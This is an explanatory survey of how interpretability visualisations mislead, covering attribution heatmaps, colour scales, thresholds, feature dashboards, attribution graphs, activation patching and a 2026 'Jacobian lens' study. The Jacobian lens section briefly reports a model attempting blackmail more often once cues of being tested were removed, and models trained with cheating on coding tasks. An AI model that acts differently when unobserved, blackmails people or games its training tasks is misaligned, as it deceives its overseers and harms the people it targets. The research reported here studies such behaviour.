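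A defender of these methods can reply that the two-pixel heatmaps don't contradict each other, because each correctly explains a different comparison. The scores explain why the output is 3 rather than the 0 a black image gives, or, with a white baseline, rather than the 1 a white image gives. Brain scans can likewise show different active areas when researchers change the comparison task. *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper, applies this idea to classes. It uses an image generator to support "one-vs-one" attributions, which explain why a network chose one class over another particular class. It also remarks that researchers typically treat the baseline as an afterthought.

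This reply seems right about baselines, and it also accounts for much of the disagreement between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. It is less clearly right about patch size and the strength of SmoothGrad's noise. Changing these settings changes the question, but few readers want to know what happens when a grey square 29 pixels wide covers part of a photograph. The reply doesn't apply to differences caused by random seeds, too few steps or too few noisy copies. Two LIME heatmaps that differ only in their seed estimate the same thing, so at least one of them is inaccurate.

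A heatmap can also mislead readers who take it as the answer to some other question. People commonly read a score of 0 as "the network ignores this", but Bilodeau and colleagues show that this does not follow. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) found the converse problem on datasets built from simple logical rules. Many methods gave a score above 0 to an input that had no bearing on the answer.

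A heatmap's caption has to state the settings as well as the method. For integrated gradients, it should name the output being explained and the baseline, and give the network's output for the baseline. It should also state how closely the scores add up to the difference between that value and the output for the original image. An occlusion map needs the size and colour of the patch, and a Grad-CAM map needs the layer. If the method uses random numbers, the caption should also state how much the heatmap changes with another seed.

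An adequate caption for the two-pixel image would be "Integrated gradients with a black baseline. The scores divide the rise in output, from 0 for a black image to 3 for this one, between the two pixels." It would be wrong to add that the second pixel doesn't matter, because turning it white would lower the output from 3 to 1, even though its score is 0.

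## Scaling, colour, thresholds and cropping

A heatmap method outputs an array of scores, and whoever turns it into a picture decides whether to keep negative scores, how to scale the array, which colours to use, which scores to hide and how much of the picture to print. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that changing how the same scores are coloured can strongly affect a reader's impression.

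### Keeping or dropping the sign

The gradient for the two-pixel image in the last section was (3, −2). Many researchers plot absolute values, which would be 3 and 2. The picture would show that the output is sensitive to both pixels, but not that brightening the second one lowers the output.

Smilkov and colleagues argue for dropping the gradient's sign for ordinary photographs. A classifier should recognise both a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright one. Brightening the ball raises the class score in the first case and lowers it in the second, so the sign depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background. But when the images are handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient does count in favour of the class. The argument for dropping the sign is also weaker for integrated gradients, where a negative score means that a pixel's change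 from the baseline lowered the output.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that heatmaps for two very different networks can look alike if they don't show which scores are positive and which are negative. In their main example, a photograph of a fireboat, pixels with negative scores always lay beside pixels with positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge get opposite signs. Such negative scores mostly add clutter. But occasionally a whole object gets negative scores because it counts against the predicted class. The researchers therefore recommend showing experts both signs at first, and leaving out the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

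Recent papers still drop the sign of the scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a 2026 benchmark, takes absolute values for every method so that it can compare methods that give signed scores with methods that give only positive ones. *Immersive Explainability* (2025), which displays a robot's navigation decisions in virtual reality, acknowledges that the sign has meaning but discards it because the size of a score matters more for its purpose. An object that raised the output then looks the same as one that lowered it by the same amount.

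How researchers treat negative scores can also decide a statistical result. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares attribution scores from four CLIP models with where people look in a scene as they hear a sentence. When the researchers set negative scores to zero, all four models showed the expected effect before the sentence named the object. Two models showed it when the researchers used a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and none showed it with the raw scores. The paper reports every version, so readers can see how much the finding depends on this choice.

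For colour photographs, the maker of the map must also decide how to combine each pixel's three scores, one per colour. If the scores are 2, −1 and −1, adding them gives 0 and the pixel disappears from the map. Adding their absolute values gives 4, which could make it one of the brightest.

### Scaling and clipping

Suppose a heatmap has six cells in a row, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0. The table gives the brightness of each cell, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), after four common treatments.

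| Treatment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the maximum | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stretch from minimum to maximum | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Clip at 0.4, then divide by the maximum | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Average with neighbours, then divide by the maximum | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1 |

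Dividing by the maximum leaves one bright cell in a dark row. Clipping first, which replaces every score above 0.4 with 0.4, makes most of the row bright. It also makes the last two cells look equal, although one score is ten times the other. Stretching turns the first cell black, as if its score were 0. Smoothing makes the fifth cell look important mainly because it is next to the sixth.

Which picture is fairer depends on how concentrated the total is. Here the sixth cell holds 4.0 of 5.2, or 77 per cent, so a picture with one bright cell is a reasonable summary. In real heatmaps the total can be spread over many more pixels. When Sundararajan and colleagues divided the fireboat's scores by the maximum, the picture showed little more than the 500 strongest pixels, which held only 7.7 per cent of the total. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, covering 80 per cent of the total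 took about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels.

They therefore recommend clipping. In the fireboat map, the pixels needed to cover 75 per cent of the positive total varied in score by a factor of about 25. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the weakest of them would have a level of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the factor to 5 and raised the level to about 50, which is visible. However, clipping also makes the top 1 per cent of pixels, about 10,000 in a picture of that size, look equally bright. Smilkov and colleagues also clip at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme values can otherwise leave a map almost entirely black.

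Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether clipping helps readers by asking five ophthalmologists to compare two displays of the same scores for 87 retinal photographs. One display was unclipped, and the other clipped scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. Two of the doctors judged each photograph. The doctors preferred the unclipped display about twice as often as the clipped one. The unclipped display more often missed features they considered important, while the clipped one more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too much, and suggested giving readers a slider to adjust the clipping.

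The doctors judged how well each display supported their diagnosis, which is a poor test of whether it shows what the network uses. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal image that is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspect that certain makes of camera had photographed more patients with certain kinds of disease, so the network may have learned to use the notch. A doctor could reasonably call the notch irrelevant, but it might be the most useful part of the map for someone checking the network.

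A slider also lets readers adjust the map until it shows what they expected. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied interactive controls, including one for filtering out information, with 24 participants. It used mock-up explanations, which keep the presentation consistent but can't show whether such controls help people understand a real network more accurately.

### Scaling images separately or together

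If all six scores were ten times smaller, dividing by the maximum would give the same picture. Under integrated gradients, the original scores would account for a change in output of 5.2 and the smaller ones for a change of 0.52, but a reader could not see this difference in the pictures. On a shared scale from 0 to 4, the brightest cell of the weaker map would have a brightness of only 0.1.

Scaling each map separately helps show where the scores are concentrated within one image, but it is misleading when comparing the strength of scores between images, classes or networks. Smilkov and colleagues compared the evidence for two classes in one photograph by scaling each class's map to between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other and colouring the result from blue to red. This shows where each class's scores are relatively strong, but if one class had much weaker scores throughout, the scaling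 would remove that difference before the subtraction.

*Expresso-AI* (2026), a study of depression diagnosis, scales the scores over a whole video clip and lets 2 per cent of them fall outside the range. Viewers can therefore compare frames within a clip, and a frame with only weak scores stays dark. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a colour range whose limit can't fall below 0.10, so a map whose strongest score was 0.04 would reach only 40 per cent of full colour instead of looking as vivid as a map with stronger scores.

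### Colour scales

The classic rainbow scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and many plotting programs offer a version called "jet". Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, explain why equal steps along it don't look equal. Yellow is the brightest colour and attracts the eye most, but it lies neither at the end of the scale nor in the middle. The greens form a wide band with little contrast. A smooth rise in the data can therefore seem to have a sharp edge at yellow, while real differences disappear among the greens. The resulting visual error can exceed 7 per cent of the displayed range.

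Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, reports that flat stretches in common colour scales can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range. The first five cells of the example lie between 0.025 and 0.1 after division by the maximum, so a flat stretch at that end of the scale could make them all look the same.

False edges are a particular problem for Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs. On a rainbow scale, a blob whose scores fall steadily from the centre appears as a set of coloured rings. A reader may mistake one of these rings for the boundary of what the network uses, although the scores fall no faster there than elsewhere.

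In a perceptually uniform scale, such as viridis or batlow, equal differences in score look equally large. Lightness also rises steadily, so readers can put the colours in order without a key, even in a black-and-white print. Crameri and colleagues add that about 8 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women have a colour-vision deficiency, and that many of them can't distinguish reds and greens of similar lightness. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive scores and red for negative ones, which could hide the sign from those readers. *See What I Mean?* (2025) compares colour scales for heatmaps among people with and without visual impairments. It measures performance as well as confidence and effort, so it can show whether the scales people like also help them.

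Signed scores need a diverging scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, detects signed data and centres the scale at zero by default. If the scores ran from −1 to 3 and the software instead put the neutral colour at the midpoint, 1, a score of 0.5 would get the colour for negative evidence.

*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (Ware, Stone and Szafir, 2023) defends well-designed rainbow scales, although all three researchers had previously written against rainbow scales. In experiments where people read a value from a key, they were repeatedly most accurate with rainbow scales. Critics often show that a portrait looks wrong in rainbow colours, but the researchers reply that people judge the shape of a face from its shading, which a temperature map doesn't depend on.

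This defence seems right for weather maps, but it is weaker for heatmaps. Readers of heatmaps usually want to know where the high scores are and what shape they form, and when each heatmap is scaled separately, its key shows scores only as fractions of its own maximum. A uniform colour scale is the safer default for heatmaps, but it corrects only how scaled scores are converted to colours, so it can't restore a difference that clipping has removed.

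### Hiding weak scores or fading them

A threshold hides every score below a chosen value. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 reduces the number of visible cells from two to one. Brain-imaging researchers have studied these cut-offs for longer than people who make heatmaps. Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) recommend highlighting the strongest results and showing as much as possible of the rest. They used data that 70 teams had already analysed independently. The teams' brain maps seemed to disagree when the weaker values were hidden, but most showed similar patterns of differing strength when those values were visible.

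Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, show how unstable a hard threshold can be. They started with 47 participants and repeatedly removed one. Removing a single person reduced the number of visible clusters by 25 per cent in one case and increased it by 18 per cent in another. Maps that faded the weaker values changed much less. The paper also presents four sets of results that look identical above the threshold, each with one active region on the right side of the brain. Below the threshold, one set has a similar region on the left, one has the opposite response there, one has almost nothing, and one looks like noise.

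To fade scores, the software makes the coloured layer more transparent where they are weak. Nilearn's *Plotting images with transparent thresholding*, a guide from a brain-imaging software project, gives a simple rule for a score *s* and a threshold *T*:

opacity = 1 if |*s*| ≥ *T*, and |*s*| / *T* otherwise.

With *T* = 0.4, the six cells have opacities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. If a new run changed the fifth score from 0.4 to 0.39, a hard threshold would remove that cell, but fading would reduce its opacity only to 0.975. The software can also make weak scores fainter by squaring the opacities below the threshold, and it can outline everything above the threshold.

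Thresholds help people read a picture. Sundararajan and colleagues also tested an outline display with the ophthalmologists, which hides weak scores, groups the remaining pixels into connected regions, and draws borders around the regions with the highest totals. On 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped map by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, they said the outlines missed important features. A cleaning step that removes small spots may be part of the reason, since some signs of this eye disease are small.

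Defenders of hard thresholds also say that strict cut-offs prevent false positives and that clinicians need definite regions. Taylor and colleagues reply that a faded map with outlines marks the same regions. This seems a good answer, because readers can look at the outlines first and then check what lies outside them.

Hard thresholds are even harder to justify for heatmaps than for brain images, where the cut-off usually comes from a statistical test. A rule such as "show the top 10 per cent of pixels" highlights a tenth of the image even if the network's output does not depend on the image at all. Fading weaker values instead of hiding them leaves more noise in the picture, but the noise can be informative. When Taylor and colleagues repeated the dead salmon experiment with another fish, the faded values formed a pattern that plainly had nothing to do with the fish's anatomy. Similarly,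 if the speckle in a heatmap is as strong across the background as on the object, readers have reason to doubt the speckle on the object too.

### Laying the scores over the photograph

Most overlays mix each pixel of the photograph with a colour from the heatmap. At an opacity of 0.5, pure red becomes pink over a white part of the photograph and dark red over a black part, although the score is the same. Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, in *Understanding the opaque‑is‑more bias and saturated‑is‑more bias for colormap data visualizations*, write that people tend to assume darker colours represent larger quantities, so the dark red may look like a higher score than the pink. They also write that people tend to assume the same of more opaque regions, which suits overlays that make lower scores more transparent.

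Another method, used in Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), shows the photograph where scores are high and darkens it elsewhere. This makes the highlighted objects easy to recognise, but all the fine detail comes from the photograph, and a black object stays black however high its score. Multiplying the scores by the pixel values causes similar problems. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the heatmap even if the original scores had none.

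Showing the photograph in greyscale keeps its colours from being confused with those of the overlay. Sundararajan and colleagues tried this, but found that it obscured the original image, which an expert may want to inspect. Outlines avoid this problem, as do the contour lines in *GeoXplain*, which readers can combine with another coloured layer. Printing the plain photograph beside the overlay is simpler and takes only a little more space.

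### Cropping

Cropping a heatmap can brighten the remaining cells as much as clipping does. If someone crops out the sixth cell of the example and then divides by the maximum, the other five have brightnesses of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, as they did after clipping, but the cell with 77 per cent of the total is missing. If the scaling comes before the crop, the five cells stay almost black, which suggests that something stronger lies outside the frame.

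For dataset examples, the maker of the figure must decide how much of each photograph to show. In a network like InceptionV1, an activation at one position depends only on part of the photograph, called its receptive field. A detector that reads 3 × 3 pixels has a field of that size, and a detector that reads a 3 × 3 block of those detectors has a field of 5 × 5 pixels. Fields grow faster in later layers because neighbouring positions are further apart in the photograph. In mixed4c they are 16 pixels apart, so each further layer of 3 × 3 detectors makes the field 32 pixels wider.

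A crop that shows the full receptive field includes everything that could have affected that activation. But in later layers the field may cover most of the photograph, so a crop that looks close enough to be useful will often cut off part of the field. In a vision transformer, a newer design in which every position can draw on the whole image, any crop may leave out something that affected the activation.

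Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls only when a dog is holding them in its mouth. Readers shown tight crops would see yellow-green fuzz and call the unit a tennis-ball detector. If they saw the whole photographs, of dogs in gardens, they would probably call it a dog detector, because the dog is the largest and most interesting thing in each picture. Printing the whole photograph with a frame around the crop, and the crop beside it, would give readers a chance to notice that the unit responds to the ball and the dog together.

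The researcher can also test the crop by replacing everything outside it with grey and running the network again. If the unit's activation stays at, say, 9, the crop contains enough to explain it. If it falls to 3, either the missing context matters or the grey itself disturbs the unit. Repeating the test with a blurred background would help tell these explanations apart.

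## Pictures of the inside of language models

Researchers who study language models draw shaded text, graphs, grids and maps of dots, because they have no photograph to lay their scores over. Most of these pictures require someone to first train a second network or choose a second prompt for comparison, and the finished figure seldom shows how much it depends on that step.

### Feature dashboards

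A feature dashboard is a page of dataset passages for one feature, with the tokens where the feature is active shaded. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took passages from four public datasets, ranging from those that activated the feature most strongly to those where its activation was close to zero. Their dashboards also list the output tokens that the feature directly makes more or less likely. These lists are more informative for features in late layers.

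The size of the dictionary affects how specific a feature looks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the dictionary grew. A dashboard headed "say 'during'" would therefore show one of several such features, each active in only some contexts. Some features also exclude cases that more specific features cover. For example, a dictionary may contain a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have more specific features.

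Even a good selection of passages can mislead. One of Haiku's features responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from text examples, mistook it for a detector of sums ending in 5. For addition, they could also plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such a plot distinguishes the two interpretations, because a detector of sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. Few other features have so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all.

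The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

An algorithm then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, making the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. An autoencoder has one direction for reading a feature from the activations and another for writing it back, so they did the pairing twice, once with each direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the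 same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. The analysts also chose the cut-off of 0.7, but the similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so a slightly different cut-off would probably give much the same result. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

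Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose also found that an older autoencoder design was more stable. Earlier studies had reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used this older design and smaller dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair to show that a run can miss a good feature. Features that more seeds found generally had better descriptions.

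How much this matters depends on the caption. "This direction is active on these passages" is true whatever the seed, but "The model has a feature for Supreme Court citations" is a stronger claim, and less certain because another run might divide the same activations differently. Failing to find a deception feature in a dictionary is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. The problem seems to persist, judging by the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

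### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their diagram, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying its first letter, and from there to "DAG". They made the graph in five steps:

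1. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. Where an autoencoder rewrites activations, a transcoder imitates a calculation. This one learned to reproduce, from a few active features, the output of the model's MLPs, which are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, which gave them a *replacement model*.
3. For the chosen prompt, they added back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as error terms. They also froze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
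4. They drew a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The strength of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight.
5. They removed nodes and edges that had little influence on the output, then grouped and named the remaining features by hand.

The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases when run without error terms. With the error terms, it matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but this isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms supply whatever the replacement model is missing.

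An error term appears in the graph as a node with nothing leading into it. The rest of the graph is usually still readable. But when someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

Pruning affects how complicated the model's method looks. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for.

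| Share of influence kept (approximate) | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs manageable. That is reasonable, but someone who saw only the 27-node version could easily think the model completes acronyms by a simple procedure.

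The type of transcoder also changes the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model builds up its answer over several layers.

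Analysts have the most freedom when they group features. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but the researchers merged them into one box because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried to automate such grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. The boxes therefore depend partly on the claim being illustrated, so the diagram isn't independent evidence for it. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan box includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

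The researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When Haiku calculated 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

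These results support the graphs, but less strongly than they first appear to. The experiments also froze the attention patterns, which nearly guarantees that the direct effects of one feature on another will match the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they typically used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

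Freezing attention can also hide the interesting part of a calculation. When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Other researchers can now make such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates them for openly available models. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the interactive version, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. This work is useful, but it is not a fully independent check, because Anthropic developed the method. It is also easier to show that other people can produce the graphs than to show that the graphs are faithful.

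### Activation-patching heatmaps

An activation-patching heatmap comes from experiments on the original model, so it needs no replacement model. The researcher starts with a clean prompt, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and a corrupted one, such as "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". After running both, they run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations at one token and one layer with those from the clean run. They record how far the answer moves from "golf" back towards "basketball". Repeating this for every token and layer fills a grid, in which the brightest cells mark where the clean activations restore most of the answer.

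The corrupted prompt serves much the same purpose as the baseline in integrated gradients. Both prompts here name a famous athlete, so a cell that carries only the information that the person is a famous athlete stays dark. If the corrupted prompt used an invented name instead, the same cell could light up, because the model would recognise only the name in the clean prompt. Some researchers replace the name with random noise, which removes more information but may put the model into states that no real text produces.

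The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two cells. In this example with invented figures, the model chooses among three sports, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. Recovery is measured on a scale from 0 per cent, the corrupted run's result, to 100 per cent, the clean run's result.

| Run | Basketball | Golf | Football | Recovery by score difference | Recovery by probability |
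|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Corrupted, cell A patched | 5 | 6 | 4 | 38% | 27% |
| Corrupted, cell B patched | 2 | 1 | 4 | 63% | 12% |

Cell B matters more if the metric is the score difference, which is the score for basketball minus the score for golf. But patching B only removes the evidence for golf, and football becomes the most probable answer. If the metric is the probability of "basketball", cell A matters more. Neither metric is wrong, but a heatmap of just one shows only part of what the two cells do.

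*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines the choice of metric and method. Such choices also affect research on circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers disable the other components. A heatmap is more convincing if the same cells stay bright with a second corrupted prompt and a second metric.

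### Two-dimensional projections

Each dot in a projection stands for a long list of numbers, such as one layer's activations for a token or the direction of a feature. *Bioinformatic Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Proteome Alternations During Infections* describes the method t-SNE, which calculates how similar every pair of lists is, places the dots, and keeps adjusting them so that similarities on the page come closer to those in the data. UMAP, the method behind the activation atlases, starts by linking each list to its nearest neighbours. As *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, it then looks for a layout whose links match the original ones as closely as possible.

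The analyst chooses the data and the settings, including the number of neighbours for UMAP and perplexity, a similar setting, for t-SNE. But no setting can preserve every distance. Suppose four features all differ from one another by the same amount. Three dots on a page can be equally far apart, but four can't. The most even arrangement of four dots is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides, so two pairs of features will look less alike than the other four pairs, although they aren't. The distortions can be much larger with thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions.

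The size of a cluster is also a poor guide to how similar its features are. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, these methods can exaggerate the differences between clusters, fail to show how dense the data are, and suggest paths that do not exist. A group of nearly identical features and a group of vaguely related ones may therefore fill equal areas. A trail of dots from "anger" to "fear" doesn't establish that the model represents a gradual transition between them.

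Biologists have argued about this at length, because they use the same maps to study gene activity in single cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data a great deal. It considers the maps counter-productive even for exploration, and recommends projections designed to test a particular hypothesis. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) replies that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of quality. It accepts that the maps do not preserve distances, but argues that they still contain useful information, as shown by measures of whether neighbours and classes stay together.

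Neither side therefore supports a caption that relies on the distance between two clusters. The reply does help someone who claims only that certain features are neighbours, which is easy to check. The researcher can calculate what percentage of each dot's ten nearest neighbours on the page are also among its ten nearest in the original data. With 10,000 dots, random placement would give about 0.1 per cent. A result of 40 per cent would mean that the map contains a lot of real information, but that most of the neighbours a reader sees are wrong.

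### The Jacobian lens, a case from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which relies on a new kind of picture. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain.

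They find these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ, the software calculates how a small change in the activations *h* at one token would change the model's final activations at that token and later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives a matrix *J*ℓ. The readout is

softmax(*W* × norm(*J*ℓ*h*)),

where norm rescales the result and *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores give a list of words that the activations, on average, dispose the model to say now or later.

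The formula returns words whatever the activations contain, so a readable list is not a finding by itself. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. The basic version can also show only concepts with single-token names. Someone has to choose which token and layer to show and how many words to print. A 100-token prompt, with 25 layers and ten words per list, gives 25,000 entries to choose from. One striking word at one position is therefore weak evidence, like a heatmap picked as the best of 20.

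The paper contains many such examples, but for several of them it also reports a systematic test.

| Illustration | What was measured more widely |
|---|---|
| Stylised drawings of the workspace's properties | Nothing in the drawings themselves |
| Readouts for six prompts, including a face, a bug in code and a protein sequence | Nothing in the figure itself |
| "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is": replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the answer from 8 to 6 | Such swaps gave the intended answer for 70% of 50 questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
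| Replacing "France" with "China" changes the answers about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 swaps of this kind worked, or 101 at double strength |
| A blackmail test in which "leverage" and "fake" appear in the readouts | Removing words about being tested raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs |

The swap of France and China shows why readers need the second column. The printed example works for every question shown, but at normal strength such swaps worked only 40 per cent of the time. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

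The blackmail experiment is good evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour in these scenarios. But the researchers used the same six prompts to run the experiment and to choose which words to remove from the readouts, so it is less clear how well their list would work elsewhere. In another study, they counted how often words from a fixed list related to deception appeared in readouts on 40 ordinary coding prompts, which left much less room for picking out striking words. The listed words appeared often in versions of a model whose training had involved cheating on coding tasks, and almost never in a version without that training.

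The most persuasive experiment measures changes in the model's answers, so its result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the words in a readout convincing. Using 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers estimated how the model represents that step without using the lens. They then split the estimate into the part the lens can express, which typically accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part produced the intended answer in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from acting through the first part, its success rate fell to 6 per cent.

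Other experiments show that the readouts are easy to misinterpret. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. A word in the readout may therefore play no part in the model's current task.

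Conversely, a word missing from the readout is not evidence that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

Sometimes the meaning of a measured pattern is uncertain. The researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. "Damn" appeared in the readout in 82 per cent of trials, against 30 per cent for the same model before its training as an assistant. It never appeared when they told the model to think about the thing. They suggest, tentatively, that the model notices its failure to suppress the thought. But they acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to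 appear, and the instruction alone might be enough.

Outside experts also scrutinized the paper unusually early. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts whom the researchers invited to respond. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. They italicized their discussion of findings that arrived after their first draft.

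## Naming what a picture shows

A label applies to far more inputs than the pictures above it show. Suppose the grid for a unit contains nine photographs of cats' faces. "Cat", "cat's face", "pointed ears", "fur" and "animal looking at the camera" all describe every photograph, so the grid gives no reason to prefer one of them. The labels differ only in what they imply about other inputs. A cat seen from behind fits "cat" and "fur" but not "cat's face", while a fox looking at the camera fits the last three. Anyone who chooses one of these labels is therefore predicting how the unit responds to such inputs, and the way to test the label is to check that prediction against the unit's activations on inputs that person has not seen.

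A label has to be tested on new inputs, because it is easy to find one that fits the inputs already seen. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay from October 2026, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The items seem unrelated until the essay points out that Italy produces them all. The example shows how people can miss a real pattern, but Italy produces so many things that the same label would fit many random lists. The label would be more credible if the neuron responded to Italian tiles but not to Spanish ones.

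### How well people predict a unit's response

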